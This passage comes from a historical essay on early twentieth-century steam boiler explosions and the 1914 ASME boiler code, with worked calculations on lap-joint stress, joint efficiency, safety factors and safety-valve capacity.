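A second shoe-factory boiler exploded at Lynn, Massachusetts, on December 6, 1906. It exploded before seven in the morning, when the factory was nearly empty, according to *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (Austin, 2012). Newspapers reported one death, but an explosion an hour or so later might have killed hundreds. Investigators recommended butt-strap joints for every boiler more than 40 inches in diameter, and in January 1907 the governor called for action in his annual address.

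The case against the lap joint was weaker for the Lynn explosion, which finally led to the law, than for Brockton. Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that the night staff at Lynn routinely shut the lower valve of the water glass so that a broken glass would leak only steam. With that valve shut, the glass no longer shows the boiler's water level, and anyone who forgets to reopen it can be badly misled, so low water may have contributed to the explosion. He also noted that the plate had torn in places away from the seam.

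In 1907 Massachusetts passed an act on the operation and inspection of steam boilers, despite objections from boilermakers who considered it needless government interference. The state also set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose first rules filled three pages. The Massachusetts General Court then passed a further law with the same title, *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908). A bill in the Massachusetts House of Representatives, *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907), would have made insurers report every inspection to the chief of the state's District Police.

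The Board of Boiler Rules still exists. The Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the current statute, provides for the board to write rules for building, installing and inspecting boilers and for working out their safe pressure, or to adopt those of a recognized engineering organization. A related section, *Pressure; safety appliances*, forbids running a boiler above the pressure on its certificate. State inspectors were already setting such limits in 1910, when one restricted a second-hand boiler near Pittsfield to 70 psi.

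Rules of this kind can limit a boiler's pressure, its age or the type of joint. A pressure limit based on a safety factor of five would have made little difference at Rochester, Brockton or Thornton, for the reasons just given. According to Farm Collector, the later national code barred lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service. That limit would not have covered the Brockton boiler, which was 13 years old, or the Rochester boiler, which was four. A rule requiring butt-strap joints on boilers more than 40 inches in diameter would have covered both, since the Brockton boiler measured 72 inches and the Rochester boiler 66. It would also have covered a 48-inch boiler in which Hartford found a lap crack that had broken through the plate in places.

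Other governments treated the lap joint as only slightly inferior. The Hongkong Government Gazette (1909) printed a formula for the working pressure of steel boilers with a constant of 19.7 for equal double butt straps and 18.4 for lap joints. The lower constant reduced a lap-joint boiler's permitted pressure by about 7 percent, in addition to any reduction for the joint's lower efficiency. Whether that was enough depended on why lap joints cracked.

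### Three explanations of the cracks

In 1897 Hartford blamed the cracks on workmanship. Boilermakers bent a flat plate into a ring by passing it between rollers, but the rollers lost their grip on the last five or six inches, which stayed nearly straight. One workman held a sledgehammer against the projecting edge while another struck the shell from the inside, until the edge lay flat against the plate beneath. They usually hammered the plate cold, because hot plates buckled. Hartford believed that the hammering started small cracks, which grew as the boiler flexed under changing pressure. It had sent printed warnings to boilermakers throughout the country.

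Others blame the rivet holes. Punching a hole leaves a ring of hard, brittle metal around it. Drilling does much less damage, and reaming a small punched hole out to size removes the brittle ring. Jim Templin, a contributor to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, argued that punching caused the cracks blamed on the lap joint. He cited research by Bruce Babcock indicating that the ASME knew this early on. Templin noted that British inspectors had recognized the danger of punched holes by the 1870s, and that British makers went on building large lap-seam boilers for pressures up to 200 psi. He and others searched for a lap-crack explosion in a boiler less than about 42 inches across with its fire inside the shell, and found none.

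Barraclough and Gibson blamed the shape of the joint. In a lap joint the two plates lie side by side, so the pulls on them are out of line by the thickness of one plate. Call the pull *P*, the width of the plates *b* and their thickness *t*. The two pulls form a turning force, or couple, of *P* × *t*, which tries to twist the joint until the plates line up. Each plate resists up to half of it, a bending moment of *Pt*/2. A bending moment *M* produces a stress of 6*M*/*bt*² at the surface of a flat plate, so

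stress from bending = 6 × (*Pt*/2) / *bt*² = 3*P*/*bt*

The direct pull adds *P*/*bt*. On the inner face of each plate, the two stresses add up to 4*P*/*bt*, four times what the ordinary calculation gives. On the outer face, the bending squeezes the metal while the pull stretches it, leaving a net compression of 2*P*/*bt*. The stress is highest at the edge of the overlap, where one plate loses the support of the other and where the Thornton plate had cracked.

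### The Sydney measurements

The two engineers spent about five years testing this result at the University of Sydney, with help from senior students. *An Experimental Investigation of the Strains in Unsymmetrical Riveted Joints*, by Barraclough, Gibson and colleagues, describes how they made lap joints from flat plates, copying the rivet size and spacing of the Thornton boiler, and pulled them in a testing machine.

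The team measured how much the plate's surface stretched by pressing a short metal bar against it. One end of the bar rested on the plate and the other on a small prism, which also touched the plate. As the plate stretched, the prism tilted and turned a mirror attached to it. An observer watched the reflection of a distant scale through a telescope, where even a tiny stretch visibly changed the reading. Because the whole plate also moved and bent under load, the team fixed a second mirror directly to the plate and subtracted its movement. They raised the load from 0.2 to 3 tons in steps of 0.2 tons, lowered it again, and repeated this with the instruments at seven places along the plate.

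The highest stress was 3.9 times the direct stress, close to the predicted four, and it occurred near the edge of the lap. In a later test, which used bolts instead of rivets and better instruments, the ratio was 3.2. When the team bent the plates beside the overlap so that the two pulls were nearly in line, the stress never exceeded twice the direct stress.

They then filled real boilers with cold water under pressure and measured how much the shells stretched. *Stresses in Lap Joints*, the part of the paper that reports these tests, concluded that the surface stress near a lap seam could be about twice the design stress. The team thought that neighboring parts of the boiler probably stiffened the joint. The estimate of twice the design stress is less certain than the figure for flat plates, because a boiler shell stretches in two directions at once and the team converted each measurement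 into a stress as if it stretched in only one.

For the Brockton boiler at 80 psi, doubling the stress gives about 15,000 psi at the surface, and quadrupling it gives about 31,000. Hartford's specification for boiler steel required an elastic limit of at least half the tensile strength, or 27,500 psi for 55,000-psi plate. Even the higher stress would not break the plate the first time the boiler was fired, but it would strain the same line of metal every time the boiler heated and cooled. A spare boiler goes through more of these cycles per hour of useful work than one that runs continuously.

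The Sydney team measured stress and did not grow a crack in the laboratory, so the link between the two rests on the accidents. Besides Thornton, Barraclough and Gibson had investigated a steam tram whose boiler exploded near Burwood, killing two drivers. The two boilers make a useful comparison:

| | Thornton | Burwood |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | Iron | Steel |
| Rivet holes | Drilled | Punched, not reamed |
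| Safety factor by the usual calculation | About 5.5 | 6 |
| Path of the crack | Straight along the edge of the lap | Along the rivet holes, with many smaller cracks |

Burwood partly supports Templin. Punching had plainly damaged the plate, and the seam that had not burst also had cracks along its rivet holes. But punching cannot explain Thornton, where the holes were drilled and the break missed them, or the five-foot crack of January 1905, which met the rivet holes only at its end. Templin believed makers had generally given up plain punching by the 1890s, but the Burwood boiler dates from 1895, and Allen described the Rochester plates of about 1893 as punched.

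Other evidence for the lap joint is weaker than it looks. Owners of old farm engines point out that some original lap-seam boilers have lasted nearly a century. But boilers still in use are the ones that did not explode, so they show that many lap seams were safe and are little evidence of how many were not. A contributor to the Lynn discussion cited a 1907 magazine article saying that lap seams in iron boilers hardly ever failed. Thornton was an exception, and New South Wales railwaymen had caught similar cracks in two other iron locomotive boilers, in 1901 and 1904.

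The evidence best supports the view that the offset between the plates created a high stress in every lap joint, while punching, hammering or a chance flaw determined where and how soon a crack began. Barraclough and Gibson took much the same view of Burwood, where they thought the punched holes determined the line of the break. They concluded that boilermakers should never use riveted lap joints.

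### Why a rule can survive a wrong explanation

In 1907 nobody had published these measurements, and Hartford had publicly blamed hammering. The recommendation to replace lap joints with butt straps was sound whichever explanation was right. A strap on each side of the plates lines up the forces pulling on them, which removes most of the bending. Nobody has to hammer one plate edge down onto the other, and a crack is more likely to leak and be noticed.

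Even Templin's explanation indirectly supports the rule. He suggested that inspectors favored butt straps because firms that made them did not, in practice, leave their rivet holes roughly punched. Once the rivets are in, an inspector can't tell how the boilermaker made the holes, but he can easily see a strap. A rule requiring drilled holes might have addressed one cause more directly, but the inspector would have had to trust the boilermaker or watch him work.

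The Hong Kong formula has the opposite weakness. It reduced the pressure for lap joints because they were known to be worse. But a reduction of 7 percent does little if bending doubles the stress at the surface, and no plausible reduction would completely stop a crack from growing. Setting the right margin requires knowing roughly how large the problem is, whereas banning the lap joint required knowing only that it was dangerous and that a better joint existed.

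The ban still ruled out sound boilers along with bad ones. If Templin is right about small boilers with internal fires, it would have cost their makers money for no benefit wherever it applied to them. It also left some danger in place, because a punched hole can start a crack in a butt-strap joint too, and because the ban covered only new boilers. Barraclough and Gibson estimated in 1911 that three-quarters of the boilers then in use had lap joints.

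### Morewood Lake

The boiler that the state had limited to 70 psi belonged to the Morewood Lake Ice Company, outside Pittsfield. It exploded on December 29, 1910, the first day of the ice harvest, and killed 17 men, many of whom had come into the boiler house to get warm or ask for work. US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA* collects newspaper reports that describe the inquest in detail.

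The boiler was an old locomotive type with lap joints, and the company ran it for only a few weeks a year. A state inspector, Franklin Forbush, had examined it in March. He ordered several repairs, including a new water glass and a clear outlet for the safety valve, before the state issued the certificate. In December the engineer, William Dunn, replaced the safety valve without telling the inspector. The new valve was larger and set to open at 80 psi instead of 70.

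On the day before the explosion, the new safety valve began to blow when the gauge showed only 35 to 40 psi. Dunn had the gauge tested at a workshop, which found nothing wrong with it, so he decided that the safety valve must be at fault. The judge later concluded that rust had probably clogged the small valve in the pipe below the gauge, keeping the full steam pressure from reaching the gauge and making it read too low. According to one witness, Dunn ordered his fireman to tighten the safety valve's spring, and the fireman gave the screw four and a half turns. When officials tested the safety valve afterward, it did not open until the pressure reached 225 psi.

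Edward Miller, a professor of steam engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a piece of the shell. He found the plate brittle but about as strong as expected, and calculated that the shell would burst at 649 psi. At the certified 70 psi, the safety factor was more than nine. It would still have been about eight at 80 psi, so Dunn's choice of valve did little harm by itself. At 225 psi it was 2.9. The false reading, and what Dunn did because of it, had reduced an unusually large safety factor by more than two-thirds.

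According to the formula, the boiler should still have held. But Miller's figure covered only the shell, and he warned that the flat plate over the firebox was probably weaker. Another engineer who examined the wreckage found very thin firebox plates and badly corroded stays. Some experts thought the pressure had risen to nearly 500 psi, which would mean the safety valve had failed even at its new setting. The evidence is not enough to determine how much of the remaining margin was lost to rust and how much to pressure.

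A safety factor works best when errors are independent. A gauge that reads slightly low uses up some of the margin, but the safety valve still limits the pressure. At Morewood Lake, the faulty gauge reading led the engineer to disable the valve. When the gauge and the valve disagreed about the pressure, he trusted the gauge, partly because he had had it checked.

Frank Hinckley, a state inspector, told the inquest that this was the only boiler to explode out of 35,000 that his department had inspected in fifteen years. He said that all the others that had exploded in the state were under insurance inspection. He was defending his department against public criticism, and insurers may have covered larger boilers at higher pressures, so the comparison is weak evidence of who inspected better. A Pittsfield alderman complained that when an engineer told the state that his boiler seemed weak, the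 inspectors gave the owner the engineer's name, and in many cases the owner fired him.

The judge found that no living person had contributed to the deaths by an unlawful act, as Dunn and his fireman had both died in the explosion. He recommended connecting every steam gauge with brass or another metal that does not rust. He also wanted a lock on the safety valve of any boiler that required a licensed engineer, with the only key held by the state inspector, much as Congress had provided for steamboats in 1852.

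## What the 1914 code required

The first printing of the code, ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), is 114 pages long. The committee submitted its final text to ASME's council in February 1915. A year later the California Industrial Accident Commission reprinted that text, changing mainly the rules for old boilers. Part I of the code covers new boilers, with separate sections for power boilers and low-pressure heating boilers. Part II covers boilers already in service.

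In its covering letter, the committee gave safe boilers as the primary object, but said it had also considered users and manufacturers and tried to avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". Much of the code therefore recorded what careful boilermakers already did. The code seldom explains its rules, but most of them match a known way that boilers failed.

### Steel that stretches before it breaks

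Paragraphs 23 to 39 specify the plate. Any plate exposed to the fire had to be firebox steel. Elsewhere the maker could use a slightly less pure grade called flange steel.

| Requirement | Flange steel | Firebox steel |
|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength, psi | 55,000 to 65,000 | 55,000 to 63,000 |
| Stress at which it begins to stretch permanently | At least half the tensile strength | The same |
| Stretch of an 8-inch sample before breaking, percent | At least 1,500,000 divided by the tensile strength | The same |
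| Manganese, percent | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Phosphorus, percent, depending on the steelmaking process | At most 0.04 or 0.05 | At most 0.035 or 0.04 |
| Sulfur, percent | At most 0.05 | At most 0.04 |

The upper limit on strength guarded against brittleness. Stronger steel was usually harder and less able to stretch, and a plate that stretches can bulge or leak before it tears. Under the code's formula, steel that broke at 55,000 psi had to stretch by at least 27 percent first, and steel that broke at 65,000 psi by at least 23 percent. The limits on phosphorus and sulfur also guarded against brittleness.

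The steelmaker had to cut three samples from every plate. The first was pulled apart in a testing machine, and the second was bent double while cold. The third was heated to at least 1,200°F, quenched in water at 80 to 90°F, and then bent double. If either bent sample cracked on the outside of the bend, the plate failed. The third test detected steel that hardened when it cooled suddenly, as an overheated boiler plate might when cold water reached it.

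Firebox steel had to pass one more test. The tester nicked a sample in three places, snapped it at each nick with light hammer blows, and searched the broken faces for any seam or cavity more than a quarter of an inch long. The National Board's *Inspection of Riveted Boilers* (2018), a set of training slides from the organization of American boiler inspectors, helps explain why the inside of the plate mattered. In a type called rimmed steel, impurities collect in the middle of the ingot and stay there when it is rolled into plate, so an inspector looking at the surface sees only the purer metal.

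These rules had the best evidence of any in the code, because every plate was tested. The exact limits were partly negotiated. They resembled those of the American Society for Testing Materials, but the committee also met steel and boiler manufacturers on September 16, 1914, and the manufacturers later proposed further changes. Their associations approved the modified version on October 9.

The steelmaker stamped each shell plate in three places with his name, the grade, the melt or slab number and the minimum strength for the grade. Because calculations used that minimum, a boiler made from plate with a tensile strength of 62,000 psi had a safety factor about 13 percent higher than calculated.

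The test on nicked samples came closest to measuring fracture toughness, but the tester was looking for cavities and did not have to record the force needed to break the steel.

### A minimum in inches

Paragraph 17 required every plate under pressure to be at least a quarter of an inch thick. Paragraph 18 raised the minimum for larger shells, in steps at diameters of 36, 54 and 72 inches.

The working-pressure formula alone would have allowed much thinner plates in small boilers. A 24-inch shell with a single row of rivets, running at 50 psi with a safety factor of five, needs less than a tenth of an inch of steel. Losing a sixteenth of an inch to rust would remove about two-thirds of that plate, but only 25% of the quarter-inch plate the code required. Rust removes roughly the same depth from thin and thick plates, so a margin in inches protects a thin plate better than a ratio does. The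 code contains no calculation for the quarter-inch figure, which probably came from experience.

Paragraph 34 allowed plates to be rolled no more than a hundredth of an inch thinner than ordered, which is 2 percent of the thickness of a half-inch plate.

### Three remedies for the same crack

Engineers had blamed the cracks in lap joints on hammering, punched rivet holes, and the offset between the two plates. The code contained a remedy for each, so the committee did not have to decide who was right.

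Paragraph 191 required boilermakers to curve the butt straps and the ends of the shell plates by rolling or pressing, "not blows". Paragraph 253 let them drill holes at full size, or punch them at least a quarter of an inch too small (an eighth in plates up to 5/16 of an inch thick) and then drill or ream them out, which removed the metal the punch had damaged. Either way, they had to finish the holes with the plates bolted together, so that the holes lined up, and then take the plates apart and remove the burrs.

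Paragraph 187 dealt with the offset by requiring butt-strap joints along the length of every power boiler shell more than 36 inches in diameter. Smaller shells could still have lap joints, but only at working pressures up to 100 psi. According to the National Board, both limits were still in the code in 1971.

The butt-strap rule was based on experience of explosions, and the Sydney measurements supported it, although the code cites neither. The limits for lap joints, 36 inches and 100 psi, look more like a compromise. A 36-inch shell of quarter-inch plate at 100 psi carries a stress of 7,200 psi around its circumference. The Brockton boiler would have carried 7,680 psi at a working pressure of 80 psi. The code therefore allowed lap joints on small shells to carry almost as much stress as the joint that failed at Brockton.

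A better argument for the limit is that small boilers do less damage when they burst. A 36-inch shell holds about a quarter as much water as a 72-inch shell of the same length, so it releases far less energy. People who later searched for lap-crack explosions also found none in small boilers with internal fires, but the code's limit depended on diameter, not on where the fire was.

The code had looser rules for heating boilers. A steam-heating boiler operating at 15 psi or less could have a lap joint in a shell up to 60 inches across. With quarter-inch plate, the stress in such a shell was at most 1,800 psi.

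### The strength of a riveted joint, step by step

Paragraph 181 set out the method for calculating joint efficiency, and the appendix gave several worked examples. In one, a butt-strap joint with three rows of rivets on each side keeps seven-eighths of the strength of solid plate despite its rivet holes.

The shell plate is 3/8 of an inch thick and the straps are 5/16. The inner strap takes all three rows of rivets, while the narrower outer strap takes only the two rows nearest the seam. Rivets are 6 1/2 inches apart in the outermost row and 3 1/4 inches apart in the other two. Each 6 1/2-inch length of seam therefore contains one outermost rivet, which passes through only the inner strap, and four others, which pass through both straps.

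The holes are 13/16 of an inch across, and each rivet has a cross-section of 0.5185 square inches after driving. The code assumed the following strengths:

- Plate pulls apart at 55,000 psi.
- Plate or strap crushes in front of a rivet at 95,000 psi.
- A steel rivet shears at 44,000 psi across one section, or at 88,000 psi if it must shear across two.

A 6 1/2-inch strip of solid plate breaks at 6.5 × 0.375 × 55,000, or 134,062 pounds. The joint could fail in six ways, each at a different load:

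| Way of failing | Calculation | Load, pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plate tears through the outermost row | (6.5 − 0.8125) × 0.375 × 55,000 | 117,304 |
| Plate tears through the second row, and the outermost rivet shears | (6.5 − 1.625) × 0.375 × 55,000 + 44,000 × 0.5185 | 123,360 |
| Plate tears through the second row, and the strap crushes at the outermost rivet | (6.5 − 1.625) × 0.375 × 55,000 + 0.8125 × 0.3125 × 95,000 | 124,667 |
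| Plate crushes at four rivets, and the fifth shears | 4 × 0.8125 × 0.375 × 95,000 + 44,000 × 0.5185 | 138,595 |
| Plate crushes at four rivets, and the strap crushes at the fifth | 4 × 0.8125 × 0.375 × 95,000 + 0.8125 × 0.3125 × 95,000 | 139,902 |
| All five rivets shear | 4 × 88,000 × 0.5185 + 44,000 × 0.5185 | 205,326 |

The first load is the lowest, so the efficiency is 117,304 / 134,062, or 0.875. The joint is so strong because the rivets in the outermost row are widely spaced. At that row, the plate carries the full load but has lost only one hole's width of metal. At the second row, it has lost two holes' width, but the outermost rivet has already transferred part of the load to the strap.

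A lap joint is less efficient. Farm Collector applied the code's method to the seams of several steam tractors built between 1895 and 1912 and found efficiencies of 68 to 74 percent. A butt-strap joint was safer and let the owner run a boiler of the same plate at a higher pressure, so buyers also benefited from the rule against lap joints.

The method has a flaw that the table does not show, which is that it allowed a higher pressure for a joint with more bending. When the straps are of unequal width, the outermost rivets pass through only the inner strap, so the pull at that row is slightly off center and bends the plate much as a lap joint does. The code also illustrated a joint with straps of equal width, which had a lower efficiency of 82 to 84 percent. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, a later version of the same text, notes that this joint avoids "eccentric stresses", meaning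 stresses from an off-center pull. The 1914 appendix did not mention this advantage.

### A 72-inch boiler under the code

Suppose a boilermaker builds a shell 72 inches in diameter from half-inch plate stamped 55,000 psi, with a joint efficiency of 0.88. A triple-riveted joint can come very close to this: in half-inch plate, 15/16-inch holes with the outermost row 7 1/2 inches apart again give 0.875. Paragraph 180 set the safety factor at five for new boilers. The calculation is

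bursting pressure = (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.88) / 36 = 672 psi

working pressure = 672 / 5 = 134 psi

With a lap joint of 70 percent efficiency, the same plate would have been limited to 107 psi, and the code prohibited lap joints at this diameter anyway.

Now suppose the boiler has several faults at once. A weak plate slipped past the mill tests, rust has thinned it by a quarter, and bad riveting or corrosion has weakened the seam. If the owner still runs the boiler at 134 psi, each fault reduces the margin left by the one before:

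| Condition | Calculated bursting pressure, psi | Safety factor left |
|---|---|---|
| New boiler as designed | 672 | 5.0 |
| Steel breaks at 50,000 psi instead of 55,000 | 611 | 4.5 |
| Rust has also reduced the plate to 3/8 inch | 458 | 3.4 |
| The joint's efficiency is also only 0.70 | 365 | 2.7 |

A little over half of the original factor remains. With the same weak steel and joint, rust would have to thin the plate to about a seventh of an inch before the boiler burst at its working pressure. An inspector who looked inside every year would have a good chance of noticing that much thinning.

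The code allowed steel that begins to stretch permanently at half its tensile strength. The new boiler's margin against such stretching is therefore 2.5, and the worn one's is about 1.4.

### What the factor of five was for

The 1914 code does not explain why the factor was five. A later foreword, in ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), says the rules were meant to protect life and property and to provide "a margin for deterioration in service" that would give the vessel a reasonably long and safe life.

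The rest of the 1914 code fits that explanation well. Tests of every plate limited how weak the steel could be, and the rolling tolerance limited how thin it could be. A half-inch plate of the weakest and thinnest steel allowed still gave a new boiler a safety factor of 4.9, and the strongest steel allowed gave 5.9. Covering bad steel in a new boiler therefore took very little of the factor, which left most of it for rust, wear and mistakes in operation.

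But deterioration can't be the whole explanation, because the stresses that the formula left out, such as those from bending and uneven heating, were present from the first day. The 1944 book also recommended extra thickness for vessels holding corrosive substances, which would have counted the same loss twice if the safety factor had been meant only for deterioration. The foreword was written three decades after the code, so it is better evidence of how engineers had come to understand the factor than of why the original committee chose it.

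The code applied a safety factor of five to the shells of power boilers, to heating boilers made of steel plate, and to flat plates between rows of staybolts, the short bolts that hold two plates together. It also applied five to certain small drum heads, which a maker could approve by bursting a sample. These parts fail in different ways, so separate calculations would hardly have given the same factor for all of them. Five was probably a convention that all the members could accept.

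The code required higher safety factors for construction its drafters trusted less. A small steam dome with a lap joint needed a factor of eight (paragraph 194). Cast-iron headers, the hollow castings that joined the tubes of some water-tube boilers, were limited to 160 psi, and a sample had to withstand at least 1,200 psi when tested to destruction. This gave a factor of at least 7.5, based on a bursting test rather than a formula.

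### Flat plates and stays

Flat plates, such as the firebox walls that may have given way at Morewood Lake, had a different formula from the shell. Under Paragraph 199, the allowed pressure rises with the square of the plate's thickness and falls with the square of the distance between stays. The formula's constant depended on how the maker fastened the stays. Half-inch plate at 150 psi needed a staybolt about every seven inches in both directions. The square law follows from how plates bend, but the code did not explain its constants.

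The code allowed a stress of up to 7,500 psi in short screwed staybolts. It required staybolt steel to have a strength of at least 50,000 psi, so the safety factor was about 6.7. This margin was useful because staybolts corrode and crack out of sight.

The code also included a cheap way to find a broken staybolt. Paragraph 200 required the maker to drill a small hole into the outer end of each staybolt, reaching half an inch past the inside of the plate, though this was optional for boilers with grates of 15 square feet or less. If the bolt cracked across the hole, water or steam leaked out. The National Board still teaches inspectors that a leaking "tell tale" hole means a broken stay. The hole exposed a hidden crack before the bolt gave way completely, which no one had managed to do for cracks in lap joints.

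The rules on heat were much less exact. Paragraph 316 prohibited feed pipes from discharging near riveted joints or furnace plates, where cold water would suddenly shrink the hot metal. Other paragraphs required room for steam pipes to expand. Boilermakers had learned where such strains caused trouble but could not yet calculate them.

### The test, the stamp and the inspector

Paragraph 329 required a hydrostatic test of every finished power boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. For the 72-inch boiler, that is 202 psi. The tester could not exceed the required pressure by more than 6 percent.

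The test pressure had to be low enough not to damage the boiler. At two and a half times the working pressure, the average stress in the metal between the rivet holes would reach half the tensile strength, and the steel might begin to stretch permanently. Testing the full factor of five would have ruined the boiler. At one and a half times the working pressure, the stress in a sound boiler was only 30 percent of the tensile strength.

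The test could still expose serious weakness. In the worn 72-inch boiler, 202 psi would stress the metal at the joint to 55 percent of its strength, enough to stretch it and perhaps make the seam leak. The test would probably miss a boiler whose safety factor had fallen only from five to four. Experience at Thornton had shown it could also miss a deep crack. The ratio of one and a half was established practice, and Congress had used it in 1852.

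Paragraph 330 guarded against leaving a safety valve disabled after the test. The valve would open before the boiler reached the test pressure, so workers had to remove it or hold it shut. If they held it shut, the code required them to use a clamp and prohibited screwing down the spring. A forgotten clamp would be easy to see, whereas a tightened spring looks normal.

Paragraph 332 required each boiler to conform "in every detail" to the rules and to carry the code stamp, the builder's name and a serial number. The steelmaker's stamps had to remain visible on the finished boiler, so an inspector could trace a plate back to its maker and check the strength used in the calculation. This made both cheating and honest mix-ups easier to find.

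The first edition was vague about who should inspect the work. Paragraph 332 did not name an inspector. Paragraph 375 mentioned inspection in passing, stating that only boilers under the power-boiler rules needed individual inspection in the shop. Many other rules, such as those on reaming holes and curving plates, depended on that inspection.

The code also had few rules for boilers after they left the shop. ASME had asked the committee for rules on the care of boilers in service too, and the committee's letter described the 1914 rules as only a portion of the task. The factor of five allowed for some deterioration, but states, cities and insurers were responsible for making sure someone checked for it.

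### Safety valves

The safety factor was based on working pressure, so the code also had to limit how far the pressure could rise. Paragraph 270 required the safety valves to release all the steam the boiler could make without letting the pressure rise more than 6 percent above the working pressure limit. In the 72-inch boiler, the pressure could reach about 142 psi, at which the safety factor was 4.7.

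To apply this rule, an engineer needs to know how much steam a valve can pass. When the valve opens, its disc lifts a small distance off its seat, and steam escapes through the narrow ring around the edge. For a valve of diameter *D* with a seat at 45 degrees and a lift of *L*, both in inches, the area of the opening is about π*D* × *L* × 0.707. The appendix calculated the flow from a formula by the engineer Napier:

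steam in pounds per second = 0.96 × area × absolute pressure / 70

The absolute pressure is the gauge reading plus 14.7 psi. In the formula, lift matters as much as diameter. By the code's table, a 3-inch valve at 100 psi passes 1,887 pounds of steam an hour if it lifts 0.05 inches, and 3,774 if it lifts 0.10 inches.

The difference in lift could decide whether a boiler was safe. Paragraph 274 put a fire-tube boiler's output at no less than 5 pounds of steam an hour for each square foot of heated surface. If the 72-inch boiler has 1,500 square feet, its valves must pass 7,500 pounds an hour. At 125 psi, two 3-inch valves with the higher lift pass about 9,200 pounds, which is more than enough. Two 3-inch valves with the lower lift pass about 4,600, which is too little.

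Earlier rules had often sized safety valves by their nominal diameter, a method that tests published in 1909 had discredited. The 1914 code corrected this for power boilers. Paragraph 273 required makers to mark each valve with its lift and the weight of steam it could discharge. Makers supplied these figures themselves, but the code limited how much they could claim. An owner could also test the valves by shutting every other steam outlet, forcing the fire to its maximum, and seeing whether the valves held the pressure down.

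The section on heating boilers kept the old method. Paragraph 358 based the valve's diameter on the area of the grate and did not mention lift. Its table had columns for pressures above 200 psi, although a steam-heating boiler could not exceed 15 psi, so the committee had probably copied the table from older rules for power boilers.

The code's heating and power-boiler tables imply different capacities for the same valve. The heating table allowed a 4 1/2-inch valve on a grate of 40 square feet. It assumed that each square foot evaporated 75 pounds of water an hour, or 3,000 pounds in all. According to the power-boiler table, that valve passes between 1,173 and about 1,900 pounds an hour at 15 psi, depending on its lift. With the fire at full strength and every other outlet closed, the pressure would rise until the valve could pass all the steam, at about 32 psi with the higher lift or 61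 psi with the lower one. The maker had tested the boiler at 60 psi, slightly below the second figure. At 61 psi, a steel heating boiler with a safety factor of five at 15 psi would be close to its calculated bursting pressure of 75 psi.

This was the most serious error in the code, because it affected the device meant to keep the pressure within the limit assumed in the calculation. The committee had enough information to avoid the error. The old table may have seemed good enough because a heating boiler rarely runs at full fire with all its outlets shut.

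Other paragraphs dealt with faults that had contributed to earlier accidents:

- No one could put a shutoff valve between a safety valve and the boiler (paragraph 278).
- The maker could not use a safety-valve spring more than 10 percent above or below its design pressure (paragraph 285). The adjustment at Morewood Lake had gone far beyond that.
- Pipes to the steam gauge had to be brass, copper or bronze (paragraph 296), as the Morewood Lake judge had recommended. Each boiler also needed a connection for a second gauge, so that an inspector could check the first one under steam (paragraph 298).
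- Shutoff valves on the pipes to the water column, the upright chamber that usually held the water glass, had to be locked or sealed open (paragraph 293).

These rules came directly from experience. The last one might not have helped at Lynn, where the night staff had shut a valve on the glass itself. The committee also did not adopt the judge's proposal for a lock on the safety valve.

### Boilers already in service

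The committee could not apply the rules for new boilers to every old one without closing much of American industry, since most boilers then in use probably had lap joints. Even requiring only a higher safety factor would have been expensive. A boiler running at 100 psi with a factor of four would have had to drop to 80 psi to reach a factor of five, which might have been too little for the engine it supplied.

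Part II therefore used the same formula with different factors. California rewrote two of the central paragraphs, 379 and 380, so its version shows what one state's engineers, owners, insurers and unions proposed:

| Boiler | Lowest safety factor |
|---|---|
| Existing butt-strap boiler, one year after the rules took effect | 4 |
| Existing butt-strap boiler, five years after | 4.5 |
| Lap-joint boiler with its shell exposed to the fire, up to 5 years old | 4.25 |
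| The same, over 5 and up to 10 years | 4.5 |
| The same, over 10 and up to 15 years | 4.75 |
| The same, over 15 and up to 20 years | 5 |
| The same, for each further five years | Another 0.5, unless the boiler's condition justified staying at 5 |

The national code barred lap-joint boilers from high-pressure service after 20 years, while California let them continue at a lower pressure.

Both approaches allowed for age, but lap cracks had also destroyed much younger boilers. California's scale would have given the 13-year-old Brockton boiler a factor of 4.75 and a working pressure of about 84 psi. Under the same code, no one could have built an identical boiler for high-pressure service. Existing boilers were no safer than new ones of the same design, but the requirements for them were lower because their owners had already paid for them.

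The low factors were easier to justify for rust than for cracks hidden under a lap joint, which can't be accounted for by measuring the plate's thickness. An inspector who uses the plate's present measured thickness in the formula has already accounted for past corrosion, so the factor has to cover only future corrosion.

The code was stricter with second-hand boilers. Under paragraph 381, a boiler that changed both its owner and its location needed a factor of 5.5, or 5 if it met the rules for new boilers. The new owner usually knew little about how the last one had treated it, and moving a boiler could strain its seams. When the strength of the metal was unknown, paragraph 385 required engineers to assume 55,000 psi for steel and 45,000 for wrought iron. The figure for iron was close to the weaker of Fairbairn's test results, but the figure for steel was the minimum for new plate, a generous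 assumption for an old boiler of uncertain origin.

Paragraph 384 used no safety factor for cracks, because the committee had no way to calculate how much strength a cracked seam had left. If anyone found a crack along the lengthwise riveted joint of an existing boiler, the permitted pressure was zero. The rule could protect people only if someone found the crack, and nobody had found the one at Brockton.

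## How the code was agreed, made law and enforced, 1911 to the 1930s

ASME had no power to enforce its code. States and cities could enforce boiler rules, but their rules differed. Massachusetts had the first state code, followed by Ohio and then Michigan, and a boiler had to meet the rules of the place where it was used. Cook, one of California's state safety engineers, says in *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of the state's boiler regulation, that makers found it difficult and expensive to comply. A maker who built boilers ahead of orders had to guess which state they would go to, or satisfy several codes at once.

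Charles Gorton chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which urged states to adopt the ASME code. He told boiler inspectors that he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps, and that it would have needed an extension to fit two more (Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*). The expense was real, though Gorton was lobbying and probably joking.

Boilermakers had already tried other ways to get a single set of rules. In 1889 their trade association adopted specifications that the Hartford insurance company had developed a year earlier, but the association could not overrule a state. Boilermakers led by Edward Meier also asked Congress to modernize the federal rules for ships' boilers. According to an undated article in the Great Lakes Art Database, they reasoned that local rules largely followed the federal ones, so if the government framed an up-to-date statute,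 "the whole country would quickly follow".

### The committee and its employers

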